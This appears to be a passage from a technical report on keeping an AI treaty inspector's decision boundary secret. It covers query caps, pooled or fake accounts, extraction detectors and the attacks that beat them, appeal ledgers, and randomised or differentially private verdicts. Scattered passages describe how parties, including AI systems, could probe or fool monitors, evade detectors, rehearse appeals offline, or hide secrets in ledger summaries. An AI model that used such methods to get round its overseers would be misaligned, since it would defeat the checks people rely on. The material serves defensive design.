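Suppose an inspector has a linear boundary over 20 features and the party wants a copy with 1% error. At the rate of d · log₂(1/α), the party needs about 20 × 6.64 = 133 verdicts, ignoring constant factors. Collecting them takes about two and a half years at one verdict a week, but about three hours at a thousand a day. The table converts some earlier counts in the same way.

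| What the party wants to find | Verdicts | One a week | One a day | 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 64 thresholds | 6 | 6 weeks | 6 days | 9 minutes |
| Linear boundary, 20 features, 1% error | 133 | 2.6 years | 4.4 months | 3 hours |
| One exempt kind of job among 1,000, on average | 500 | 9.6 years | 16 months | 12 hours |
| Linear boundary, 68 features, 0.1% error | 680 | 13 years | 22 months | 16 hours |
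| Trained network, four hidden layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | 102 million years | 15 million years | 15,000 years |

A ten-year agreement with weekly verdicts produces about 520 of them, enough for the first three searches. A party that can't construct its own cases needs around d/α = 2,000 verdicts to find the 20-feature boundary, which would take 38 years of weekly inspections. The formula that gives 133 leaves out constants, so it doesn't establish that a cap of 130 would be low enough.

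### What a cap does to deterrence

The operator of a public interface loses little by limiting each customer's queries. An inspector's verdicts deter violations, so a cap on verdicts can also be a cap on deterrence. In the earlier payoff example, the state gains one point for each undetected unit over the limit and loses 64 points for a "violation" verdict. Suppose a budget forces the inspector to examine each period only with probability p. If the state runs j units over the limit, for any j up to 64, its expected payoff is

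(1 − p) · j − p · j²/64.

If the inspector examines every period (p = 1), the state does best to comply. If the inspector examines half of the periods, the state does best at 32 units over the limit and gains 8 points a period on average. If the inspector examines a quarter of them, the state does best at 64 units over and gains 32 points. The penalty has to rise to 64/p points to make compliance the best choice again, which is 128 points if the inspector examines half of the periods.

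A fixed budget also runs out, and the party can then do what it likes unless the two sides agree on a new budget or replace the inspector with one that has a different boundary.

Unlike a public interface, an inspector can choose what to examine and when. Suppose it examines one computing job in a hundred, picked at random, and never flags a lawful job. A state hides one test job of 132 units among lawful ones. If the state cannot tell which job was examined, it learns about 0.005 bits from the verdict on average instead of a full bit, because "no violation" usually means only that the inspector examined a different job.

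The state can recover the full bit by making all hundred jobs identical tests, but that means a hundred violations instead of one. It also learns more if it can see which files the inspector opens, as the audited party can in Rowstron's system. Random selection makes real violations harder to find, as well as the boundary. A single prohibited job has only a 1% chance of being examined, so the penalty again has to be large.

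The drawbacks of a cap depend on which verdicts it covers. In a requested check, a party asks for a verdict on something it is considering. The party fully controls the query, and the check adds little deterrence, so the main drawback of a tight cap is that honest parties get less guidance.

Appeals are harder to cap. If the inspector wrongly flags 5% of lawful conduct, a law-abiding party can expect 2.6 false alarms in a year of weekly inspections. With a cap of two appeals a year, it would have at least one false alarm it could not appeal in almost half of all years, compared with about 1.5% of years under a cap of six. It may be better to count only failed appeals, since an honest party should win most of its appeals. A cap on all inspections directly reduces deterrence, so it makes sense to limit requested checks and failed appeals first.

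### Ways around a cap

A cap on each party does not limit a group that shares its transcripts. Suppose 20 companies answer to the same inspector with the 20-feature boundary. The search runs along 20 independent lines, so each company can take one. Seven halvings narrow the search on a line to less than 1% of its length. The group finishes in seven weeks, and no company uses more than seven verdicts.

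Companies can learn from each other's verdicts without conspiring if both the verdicts and the conduct behind them are public. Giving each company an inspector with a different hidden boundary would make shared transcripts less useful. But then two companies could do the same thing and receive different verdicts, which would be hard to justify to the one accused of a violation.

A single party can also spread its queries over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The accounts had 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 each, so a limit of 1,000 per account would not have stopped the average one. One commercial proxy service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated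 customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

This illustrates how little a limit per account achieves when accounts are easy to create. But it is the company's own description of its competitors' conduct. It also concerns copying Claude's abilities from full answers, so it offers no evidence on how many verdicts it takes to copy a boundary.

A query budget has to cover everyone who could pool verdicts, which requires the other side to know who controls whom. A state can't easily pose as many states, and a treaty names its members. A company can more easily split its queries among subsidiaries and contractors. If the inspected party is an AI system, thousands of copies of it may be running at once, and copies that share a memory also share a record of queries and verdicts.

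No query budget works if the party has a private, identical copy of the inspector, because it can then run as many uncounted queries as its computers allow. The auditor in a box has this weakness because its model is open. Its designers acknowledge that a party could practise on its own machines until it found an input it was confident would fool the model.

Keeping the model's weights secret would make the budget meaningful again, but at least one side would then have to trust a model that it cannot examine. A stolen copy would do the same damage as a published one, and the theft may go undetected. If the weights are public and only a threshold is secret, the party can do all its other experiments offline and use its verdicts only to find the threshold. If the threshold has 64 possible values, six verdicts are enough to identify it.

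### Recognising a search from its history

A budget treats all queries alike, whereas a detector of probing looks for a series of queries that an honest party would be unlikely to make. The state that tries 132, 116, 124, 128, 130 and 129 units is visibly closing in on a point. Software could detect this without knowing where the limit is, so it might catch a party even when the inspector passes the party's violations. The inspector retains nothing between queries, so a separate system would have to store the history.

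*PRADA* (2018) presents an early detector for model extraction. For each new query, the detector measures the distance to the most similar stored query from the same client with the same label. Honest clients' distances roughly follow a bell curve, but an attacker who builds queries in controlled steps produces spikes. The detector raises an alarm when the distances deviate too far from the curve.

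In tests on a model that recognises handwritten digits, the detector caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, one attack went undetected until the researchers made the detector more sensitive. At that setting, it also raised many false alarms on an honest client, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The researchers concede that an attacker could avoid detection by adding three to ten times as many queries, or by splitting the attack among enough clients.

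*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of multiple accounts by comparing each new image with stored images from all users. The detector reduces each image to 50 short codes and flags it if more than 25 match those of any earlier image. It targets attackers who make many small changes to one image until a classifier mislabels it. In tests, it detected all five attacks on all four image tasks, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of honest queries. Detection usually took two to seven queries, although one slow attack took up to 48 on average.

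Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who waits for the detector to erase its records. With daily erasure, the fastest attack they tested would still take 1,092 days, or about three years. An inspector that handles one case a week would store so little that it would never need to erase its records.

These results did not hold against attackers who adapted to the defence. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, raised the success rate of attacks on four such detectors, including Blacklight, from almost 0% against the best of them to almost 100% on several datasets. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) likewise warns that detectors based on query patterns may fail against attackers who imitate ordinary use. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off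 for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive theoretical upper bounds on detection rates for detectors that look for similar queries, and show that better detection brings more false alarms.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares whole batches of traffic. The method represents the meaning of each language-model query as a list of numbers, then tests whether a batch of 1,500 queries differs from past honest traffic by more than honest batches differ from one another. The table compares this method with a version of the 2018 detector that Liu, Guo and Dong adapted to the same task.

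| Share of the batch that comes from the attacker | Detected by Liu and colleagues | Detected by the adapted *PRADA* |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |

An inspector would have trouble using either method, because both need far more queries than it receives. At one verdict a week, a batch of 1,500 takes 29 years to fill. The 2018 detector needs more than 100 distances before it gives a result, which takes almost two years. By contrast, a search among 64 thresholds takes six weeks. Blacklight's approach of comparing individual cases suits an inspector better, but someone would have to define what makes two computing jobs similar.

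### When honest parties look like probers

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, asks what an operator can learn from queries alone when nothing else links a group of accounts. Khilar, an independent researcher, designed a monitor that looks for a group of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way. Khilar used about a million real chat messages to design the monitor, then evaluated it once on 17 later weeks not used in the design. The simulated attacker spread its queries over 50 accounts, each no busier than a typical user's.

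The monitor caught straightforward copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none during development. When the attacker added ordinary requests to every account, one version of the monitor still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks. In these tests, campaigns that evaded every detector transferred at most 42% as much ability as an easily detected one.

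However, the attacker's accounts made up between 14% and 50% of those monitored. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Detection also fell sharply when a campaign was already growing during the weeks used to set the alarm threshold. An inspector with a handful of named parties would avoid the problem of small shares but would still have trouble setting a threshold, because there may be no period when a party was known to be honest.

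The monitor also confused honest work with copying. When a few accounts ran a standard mathematics test on the model, a normal way to evaluate it, the alarm went off in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as for a real campaign. Khilar gives a simple bound for such cases. Suppose honest users produce the same pattern as an attacker in a share π of weeks. If a detector flags that pattern with probability x, it raises false alarms in at least πx of weeks. To keep false alarms below α_F, it must keep x below

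α_F/π.

An honest company could easily produce the same record as a prober. After a "violation" verdict, it might change the job slightly and resubmit it, perhaps several times, until it passes. If honest companies do this in one year out of five and the parties tolerate false accusations in 1% of years, a detector can catch at most 5% of the probers with such records.

A difference between honest and dishonest records helps only if it is large enough to detect in time. Each inspection's record has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a prober would produce it divided by the probability that an honest party would. Let D be the average natural logarithm of this ratio. Khilar applies a classical result that the best test needs about ln(1/α_F)/D observations on average, where α_F is the false alarm rate. At a 1% rate, the numerator is 4.6. The search among 64 thresholds ends with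 its sixth verdict, so detecting it by then requires D to be at least 0.77. This means a prober must typically be a little more than twice as likely as an honest party to produce each record.

The other difficulty is how to respond to an alarm. Blacklight stops attacks by refusing to answer suspicious queries, but an inspector that refused to judge suspicious conduct would be letting it through. An alarm would have to lead to closer scrutiny, such as a visit by human inspectors. At a false-alarm rate of 2% a week, an honest party would receive such a visit about once a year. A dishonest party would also learn from the visit which behaviour arouses suspicion, so any leakage limit has to cover alarms as well as verdicts.

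### The appeals ledger

The auditor in a box allows a flagged party to appeal by providing more evidence or proposing another question that would settle the matter. The box evaluates the appeal using prompts that both sides have signed. A dishonest party could use the same procedure to submit one slightly altered version after another until one passes.

To discourage this, the designers propose a public ledger for each plan. The box can add entries to the ledger, but nobody can remove them. It lists every rejected query, every appeal and every rejected appeal. When an appeal succeeds, a language model inside the box adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name."

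An honest party's ledger should show an occasional correction that succeeds at the first attempt, while a prober's should show a string of rejections. Suppose, using made-up rates, that honest parties win 90% of their appeals, probers win half, and appeals are independent. The chance of three rejections in a row is then 0.1% for an honest party and 12.5% for a prober. The real rates would depend on how often honest parties misjudge their own cases.

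A party that probes patiently may leave almost no trace in the ledger. The state that climbs one unit at a time from 101 can go through as many as 63 inspections and leave only one rejected query. Also recording the passes would expose the climb, but only if the record included some information about the conduct inspected, such as Blacklight's short codes.

Offline practice is a more serious problem. A party can rehearse its appeals on its own copy of the model and file only the version that works. Its ledger then shows one successful correction, just as an honest party's would. The ledger is therefore useful mainly if the party can't reproduce the inspector's judgement on its own machines.

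The ledger also discloses information. At eight bits per character, the 28-character summary about the misspelled name could hold 224 bits, which weekly one-bit verdicts would take more than four years to disclose. Few summaries would carry that much private information, but a dishonest model could choose its words to pass on a secret. Requiring the model to choose from a fixed list of eight reasons would reduce the limit to three bits per successful appeal.

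Anyone subject to a similar inspector can also read the ledger to learn which corrections reversed a verdict, without using any of their own query budget. Most of these entries concern conduct the inspector flagged by mistake, so they are of little use to a cheat. But if a cheat wins an appeal, every other reader can learn roughly how from the summary. Restricting the ledger to the two sides and a small appeals panel would prevent this, but it would also remove the public scrutiny that was meant to discourage repeated attempts.

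## Random errors added to verdicts

An inspector can also protect its boundary by making each verdict less reliable. In randomised response, the inspector works out its true verdict, then reverses it with a fixed probability q before releasing it. The method comes from surveys on sensitive subjects such as drug use. Each respondent privately flips a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully, so a single answer doesn't prove whether that person has used drugs. Randomised response also satisfies differential privacy, but its effect on a search is easier to understand when measured in bits.

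### What a noisy verdict still reveals

Let B be the hidden boundary and Z the released verdict on one query. The verdict's information about the boundary is

I(B; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | B).

Someone who knew the boundary would know the true verdict and be unsure only whether the inspector had reversed it. The second term is therefore h(q), the entropy of a two-valued outcome with probabilities q and 1 − q. The first term is at most one bit, so a released verdict carries at most

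1 − h(q) bits.

This maximum is the verdict's capacity. At q = 10%, h(q) is 0.47 and the capacity is 0.53 bits. At q = 50%, the capacity is zero, but the verdicts are then no better than coin tosses.

The state in the 64-threshold example has six bits to find, so it now needs at least 6/0.53, or about 12, verdicts instead of six. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares such a search to sending a message over an unreliable line. In long searches, log₂ N/(1 − h(q)) verdicts are necessary and sufficient on average. A short search needs a few more to confirm its answer. The main terms of a lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) give about 14 verdicts for 95% confidence and 16 for 99%.

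To search efficiently, the state gives every threshold a probability, starting at 1/64. After each verdict, it multiplies the probabilities of thresholds that agree with the verdict by 0.9 and the rest by 0.1, then rescales them all to add up to 1. A "violation" at 132 units leaves the thresholds from 101 to 132 with 90% of the total probability. The state then queries the amount that splits the total most evenly. A reversed verdict makes the true threshold look less likely but never rules it out. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) proves that a search built on such updates needs the minimum number of queries, apart from terms that matter less as the search grows.

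### Fresh errors and fixed errors

If the inspector draws a new error for every verdict, a party can submit the same conduct several times and take the majority verdict. At a 10% reversal rate, the majority of five verdicts is wrong 0.9% of the time. A state that gets five verdicts at each of the six steps, 30 in all, finds the threshold about 95% of the time, compared with 53% if it tries each amount only once.

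Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) that repetition defeats any defence that reverses each verdict with a probability below one half. They also copied a linear classifier with 64 features from its labels, using 900 queries when no labels were reversed and 36,546 when 40% were. The two cases used different algorithms, but the 41-fold increase is close to the 34-fold increase that the lower capacity implies. At the price they assumed for a public interface, the errors raised the attacker's bill from 9 cents to $3.65. At one inspection a week, the same errors would lengthen the search from 17 years to about 700.

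The inspector can choose a random error once for each job and reuse it, so that resubmitting the job returns the same verdict and reveals nothing new. *RAPPOR* (2014), a system for collecting statistics from users' software, does this with a "permanent randomized response", a noisy answer that the software stores and reuses.

Fixed errors stop a party from averaging them away by repeating the same job, but the party can change the job slightly and draw a new error. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes the same trick against Diffix, a system that adds noise to answers from a database. An analyst who wants to know how many people work in a department can count those aged 21 and those not aged 21, then add the two counts. Repeating this with other ages gives the same total with new errors, which the analyst can average away. The designers' repair ties part of the noise to each condition in the query,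 so the department's part never changes. Even so, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, inferred private facts about individuals from Diffix, partly by rewording queries to keep their meaning but draw different noise.

An inspector could tie its errors to broad features of a job, such as its type and its size to the nearest ten units, so that renaming a log file would not affect whether the verdict is reversed. But permanently reversing a "violation" verdict creates a new loophole. If the inspector permanently passes 10% of the violations it would otherwise flag, a party that tries different versions of a large violation will find one that passes after ten attempts on average, and can then use it in every later period. With fresh errors, that same version would have a 90% chance of a "violation" verdict each time.

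### Tests on models that release only labels

Many defences against model extraction alter the probabilities that a model publishes, but an answer-only inspector doesn't publish any. *ADS-C* (2026), for example, is designed against attackers who train on those probabilities. Defences that perturb every answer regardless of who asked have to keep the changes small, and *D-ADD* (2025) says such defences give minimal protection against attackers who use only labels.

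Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues tested label errors directly in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025). The original models classified the nodes of a network, such as products that people buy together. The attacker obtained only 100 labels, chosen to cover the data as evenly as possible, and the defence gave each label a 10% chance of being changed. The table gives the accuracy of the original models and the copies, averaged over three runs.

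| Data | Original | Copy without label errors | Copy with 10% label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 96.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| CS | 93.9% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| Reddit | 94.8% | 82.5% | 79.1% |
| Photo | 93.0% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | 65.5% | 62.7% |

The errors lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points, but they affected honest users more. Changing a tenth of the labels would reduce the accuracy of the answers on the Physics data from 96% to about 86%, below the stolen copy's accuracy. The attacker didn't need to repeat any queries, probably because training on many labels smooths out scattered mistakes.

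Another approach is to add errors only near the boundary, where a copier learns most. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes a defence that, in the tested setting, reversed 48% of labels within a fixed distance of the boundary and none elsewhere. Each verdict inside that strip carries only about a thousandth of a bit of information about the true label. Yet *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) reports that the extraction rate could still come close to 90% with many queries. A cheat can also search for the point where the strip ends and its conduct passes every time.

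Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, describe a defence that combines errors near the boundary with fixed errors. They study systems that use hidden predictions to choose the best of several options, such as which videos to recommend, and treat ordinary classifiers as a special case. When the predictions are close to a boundary between options, the defence picks one of the neighbouring options at random, stores the choice and returns it whenever the same set of options comes up. In simulations, three attacks recovered the undefended model almost exactly with 3,000 queries. The defence increased the attacks' errors at the same number of queries and made the system's decisions only modestly worse.

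These attackers treated every answer as correct, and Elmachtoub and colleagues leave attackers who account for the defence to future work. The defence also looks much weaker for an inspector with two verdicts. The only neighbouring options are then "violation" and "no violation", so the stored choice would be the same all along the boundary. The defence would only move the boundary a short distance, and a party could find the new one as easily as the old.

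### False accusations

Suppose 1% of inspected conduct is in violation and the inspector's only errors are the deliberate reversals, which occur at a rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 inspections, 100 concern violations, and 90 of these produce a "violation" verdict. The other 9,900 concern lawful conduct, and 990 of these produce a "violation" verdict. Only 90 of the 1,080 accusations, or about 8%, are true.

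*Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (2025) gives the general formula. If x is the share of conduct in violation, p the chance that a violation produces an accusation and η the chance that lawful conduct does, the share of true accusations is

xp/(xp + (1 − x)η).

The share depends heavily on x. If half of all inspected conduct were in violation, 90% of the accusations would be true. The table keeps x at 1% and varies the reversal rate.

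| Reversal rate | Capacity (bits) | Minimum verdicts for 64 thresholds | Accusations that are true | False accusations a year for a lawful party inspected weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 7 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 12 | 8% | 5 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 32 | 3% | 13 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 207 | 1.5% | 21 |

In this example, a reversal rate of 10% gives the inspector about six more weeks of secrecy but subjects a lawful party to five false accusations a year. If each accusation brought a penalty, the inspector would punish eleven lawful acts for every violation. Accusations that brought no penalty because everyone knew most were false would not deter anyone.

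*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models how honest applicants respond to audits that sometimes flag them by mistake. Under its assumptions, more frequent audits first drive out the cheats. After that, extra audits only harm honest applicants, who eventually stop applying. Similarly, a state that complied with a treaty might leave it if the inspector wrongly accused the state every ten weeks.

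### One-sided errors and second checks

An inspector can avoid adding false accusations by making its random errors one-sided. It changes a "violation" verdict to "no violation" with probability s and never changes a "no violation" verdict. Accusations are then as trustworthy as the inspector's own judgement, and the errors reduce confidence only in "no violation" verdicts, which a cheat relies on.

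For the same error rate, one-sided errors hide less. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) connects the length of a search to the capacity of a channel whose two answers have different error rates. With one-sided errors, this capacity is

log₂(1 + (1 − s)·s^(s/(1 − s))) bits.

If the inspector wrongly clears conduct it should flag with probability s, each verdict carries at most 0.76 bits of information at s = 10% and 0.32 bits at s = 50%. The state therefore needs at least 8 or 19 verdicts, respectively, to find one of 64 thresholds. If the inspector draws a fresh error each time, the state can still detect wrong verdicts by submitting the same conduct repeatedly. At s = 50%, conduct that should be flagged has only a 1 in 128 chance of receiving seven clean verdicts in a row.

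The other way to protect honest parties is to confirm every accusation before releasing it. If a second check makes independent errors at the same 10% rate, 81 of the 90 true accusations and 99 of the 990 false ones survive. The share of accusations that are true rises from 8% to 45%, and a third check would raise it to 88%. Each check also misses a tenth of the violations that reach it.

The errors must be independent from one verdict to the next. Running the same model on the same records again would add new deliberate errors but repeat its own mistakes.

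The second check must also remain confidential. A party that saw both the first accusation and its withdrawal would have two verdicts on the same conduct, and would learn the true verdict if the second check had no deliberate errors. If the inspector releases only the final result of two noisy checks, it carries at most 0.59 bits, slightly more than the 0.53 bits of a single noisy verdict. If the second check is free of errors, it removes every invented accusation but does not restore the suppressed ones, so the final verdict has one-sided errors and carries at most 0.76 bits.

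### Random thresholds and random selection

Errors in verdicts also weaken the penalty. In the earlier payoff example, 64 points were just enough to make compliance the state's best choice. If the inspector reverses verdicts with probability q, the expected payoff from running j units over the limit, for j up to 64, is

−64q + qj − (1 − 2q)·j²/64.

At q = 10%, the state loses 6.4 points a period by complying and 6.2 points by running 4 units over. Raising the penalty to 72 points makes compliance better than any excess in this range. But the random errors also let very large violations, which the inspector would otherwise always flag, pass 10% of the time, so a state that can run more than 576 units over the limit does better by cheating even with the higher penalty.

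The inspector could instead draw a new threshold from the range 101 to 164 for every inspection and apply it without error. Lawful conduct always passes, and an excess of 64 units or more always fails. The inspector uses each threshold only once, so the state learns nothing about the next threshold from a verdict on 132 units. The state therefore faces the same gamble in every period, and the original penalty of 64 points is still enough after a thousand verdicts. If the threshold were fixed, a state could find it and then expect to gain 31.5 points in every later period.

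A designer who could measure computing exactly would set the threshold at 101 and leave no gap. A random threshold makes sense when the inspector's estimates are uncertain and some leeway is needed to avoid false alarms. If the leeway is always 30 units, a state can learn to use all of it, but if the leeway varies, the state can learn only its chance of passing. Even after 100 inspections of the same amount, it would know that chance only to within about 10 percentage points.

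Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a similar defence that draws a new linear boundary for each query. Efficient searches failed because they concentrate on cases near the boundary, where the answers were nearly random. A slower method recovered the average boundary by labelling randomly chosen cases and averaging them. It took up to 10,000 queries to reach an error of about 0.1 and about 10 million to reach 0.001. An inspected party would need 192 years to collect 10,000 weekly verdicts.

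However, drawing new boundaries does not close a gap they all share. If the inspector never counts computing rented abroad, a party can use that gap at any threshold.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that randomised classifiers can be necessary for the most efficient outcome, but that whoever runs the classifier has reason to stop randomising. Under a treaty, the other side might prefer to apply the strictest threshold every time. An attested inspector could solve this problem if neither party can predict or influence the draw, because both can check that the agreed code draws the thresholds. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that randomised rules can be harder to game than fixed ones but warns that existing regulations may limit their use. A party might well also object if two identical jobs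 received different verdicts.

The third place to add randomness is the choice of what to inspect. If the party cannot tell whether the inspector examined a job, an unexamined violation looks the same as one whose verdict the inspector suppressed. Skipping 10% of periods then has the same effect on leakage and deterrence as a one-sided error of 10%. The table compares the options for a fixed threshold, except in the third row. The penalties apply to a state that knows only the range of thresholds and can exceed the limit by at most 64 units.

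| Randomness | What the state can still learn | Penalty needed for compliance | Lawful conduct falsely accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts reversed | The threshold, in about 14 verdicts | 72 points | 10% |
| 10% of "violation" verdicts suppressed | The threshold, in at least 8 verdicts | 71 points | None |
| New threshold for each inspection | Only the odds of passing | 64 points | None |
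| 10% of periods skipped secretly | The threshold, in at least 8 periods | 71 points | None |

If the state can see which periods the inspector skips, it ignores them and finds the threshold in about seven periods on average. But keeping the selection secret can weaken deterrence, as transport companies know from ticket inspections. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) explains that plain-clothes inspectors may catch more fare dodgers because passengers cannot adjust their behaviour, but uniformed inspectors deter more people from travelling without a ticket. An inspected party should therefore know how often inspections happen, but not which jobs they cover.

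Larger penalties can offset rarer inspections, but *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* notes that if penalties had no cap and false accusations did no harm, this reasoning would lead to almost no audits and unlimited penalties. Real inspectors make mistakes even when nobody adds errors on purpose, and larger penalties make each mistake more harmful to a party that followed the rule.

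## What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy measures how well random errors hide a secret. Its definition compares two versions of the secret that differ only in one specified part, the protected unit. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two such versions D and D′ and any output t,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(D) = t] / Pr[M(D′) = t] ≤ e^ε.

At ε = 0.1, no output is more than about 1.11 times as likely under one version as under the other, so the output reveals very little about the unit. At ε = 5, the factor is about 148, and the guarantee offers little protection.

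The formula doesn't specify the unit of protection. For an inspector, it could be one record in the training data, the inspector's internal random choices, or the position of the boundary.

### Records, random choices and the boundary

Suppose designers train an inspector on 10,000 labelled computing jobs, and one label rests on secret intelligence about a hidden data centre. If the training is differentially private, with each labelled job counted as one record, the inspector's behaviour reveals little about whether that job was in the data. This holds for any number of verdicts, because the inspector computes them from the trained model without using the training records again.

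Differential privacy does not protect the inspector's decision boundary. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes the aim of differential privacy as allowing statistical analysis of a database without leaking information about individuals. A decision boundary is a statistical pattern. If 2,000 of the 10,000 jobs ran on computers rented abroad and all 2,000 are labelled "lawful", the inspector will learn to pass such jobs with or without any one record. A party can find that gap from verdicts even while the privacy guarantee holds.

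*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* separates data privacy, which hides individual values, from model privacy, which protects a finished model. A survey, *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), notes that differential privacy was not originally meant to protect against model extraction.

Hiding the inspector's random choices is more useful. Suppose an inspector picks 10 of a state's 1,000 machines at random when a treaty begins, keeps the selection secret, and checks the same ten at every inspection, reporting "violation" whenever one of them runs an undeclared job. The state can divide its machines into 20 blocks of 50 and run undeclared jobs on one block at a time. At most ten blocks contain a checked machine, so after 20 verdicts the state knows at least 500 machines that the inspector never examines. If the inspector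 drew a new sample each time, undeclared jobs on 500 machines would go undetected only about once in 1,000 inspections.

To hide the threshold, a designer must treat any two possible thresholds as neighbouring versions of the secret. With 64 equally likely thresholds, the party's best guess is then right with a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 63), or about 4% at ε = 1. However, for amounts where the possible thresholds would give different verdicts, the inspector's verdict must be almost independent of its actual threshold. The inspector can pass 100 units and flag 164 without error, but between those amounts it can hardly apply its own threshold. Using a new random threshold for each inspection meets this condition with ε = 0, because there is no lasting threshold to hide.

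### The cost of protecting every verdict

With randomised response, a released "violation" has probability 1 − q if the true verdict is "violation" and q if it is "no violation". The privacy loss per verdict is therefore

ε = ln((1 − q)/q).

A 10% reversal rate gives ln 9, or about 2.2. Reaching ε = 0.1 takes a reversal rate of about 47.5%.

Privacy losses also add up over a series of verdicts, a property called composition. The table gives the simple sum for a year of weekly inspections and the minimum number of verdicts a party needs to find one of 64 thresholds if each verdict gets a fresh error.

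| Reversal rate | ε per verdict | ε after 52 verdicts | Minimum verdicts for 64 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 114 | 12 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 57 | 32 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 21 | 207 |
| 47.5% | 0.10 | 5.2 | about 3,300 |
| 49.5% | 0.02 | 1.0 | about 83,000 |

A more careful calculation gives a lower total when each loss is small. If the parties accept a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, k verdicts cost at most

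ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1).

The first term grows with the square root of k. For 520 verdicts at ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million, the total is about 17.5, compared with 52 for the simple sum. At a 10% reversal rate, the second term alone adds 17.6 per verdict, so the simple sum gives a smaller total.

The noise that protects the boundary also defeats the purpose of the inspection. At a reversal rate of 47.5%, the inspector flags violations 52.5% of the time and lawful conduct 47.5% of the time. The other side would need about 1,080 verdicts, or 21 years of weekly inspections, to tell a state that always cheats from one that never does, with a 5% chance of error either way.

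### Noise near the boundary

As with the defences described earlier, heavy noise does less damage if the system adds it only near the boundary. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) takes this approach because small amounts of noise rarely change a label.

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, had already combined this idea with a formal guarantee. They define a sensitive zone of all cases within a distance Δ of the boundary. For two cases in the zone, let y₁ and y₂ be the true verdicts and A(y₁) and A(y₂) the released ones. Boundary differential privacy requires

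e^(−ε_B) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^(ε_B).

A party that sees both released verdicts should remain unsure whether the two cases lie on the same side of the boundary. To achieve this, the system reverses verdicts in the zone with probability

½ − √(e^(2ε_B) − 1)/(2 + 2e^(ε_B)).

For small values, ε_B is about ε²/2, where ε is the parameter of ordinary differential privacy, so the same noise looks much more protective when it is reported as ε_B. At the main test setting of ε_B = 0.01, the formula gives a reversal rate of 46.5%, which corresponds to an ordinary ε of 0.14 per verdict. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* gives the rate as 48%, which is the figure mentioned earlier for this defence.

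The system tests whether a case is in the zone by shifting it by Δ in both directions along each feature and checking whether the model's verdict changes. With 113 features, this can take 226 extra runs of the model. The system also stores its noisy answers and repeats them if it receives the same case again.

Zheng and colleagues tested the defence on data about mushrooms and incomes, using logistic regression and a small neural network. Features ranged from −1 to 1, and Δ was 1/8. The attacker used up to 20,000 queries to search along lines for the boundary. The defence reduced the copy's agreement with the original on sensitive cases by up to 12%, and more than 80% of the released answers were still correct in three of the four combinations of data and model. When overall agreement was equal, the defence reduced agreement on sensitive cases by 5% to 7% more than noise spread evenly over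 all cases did.

The width of the zone mattered more than the amount of noise. Widening it from 1/64 to 1/8 reduced agreement by up to 12%, but raising the reversal rate from about 22% to 46.5% reduced it by at most 4%. An inspector therefore needs a wide zone of unreliable verdicts to benefit from the defence. The defence also had little effect before 5,000 queries, which would take 96 years at one verdict a week.

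*Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, a later version by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, extends the method to image-recognition networks. The method reduced agreement by only 4% and 2.7% on the two networks when the attacker sought out the boundary, and by 1.5% when the attacker chose images at random. Another variant adds noise to all cases but concentrates it near the boundary. It gave much stronger protection, but lowering ε_B from 0.64 to 0.01 changed the share of correct answers by 35%.

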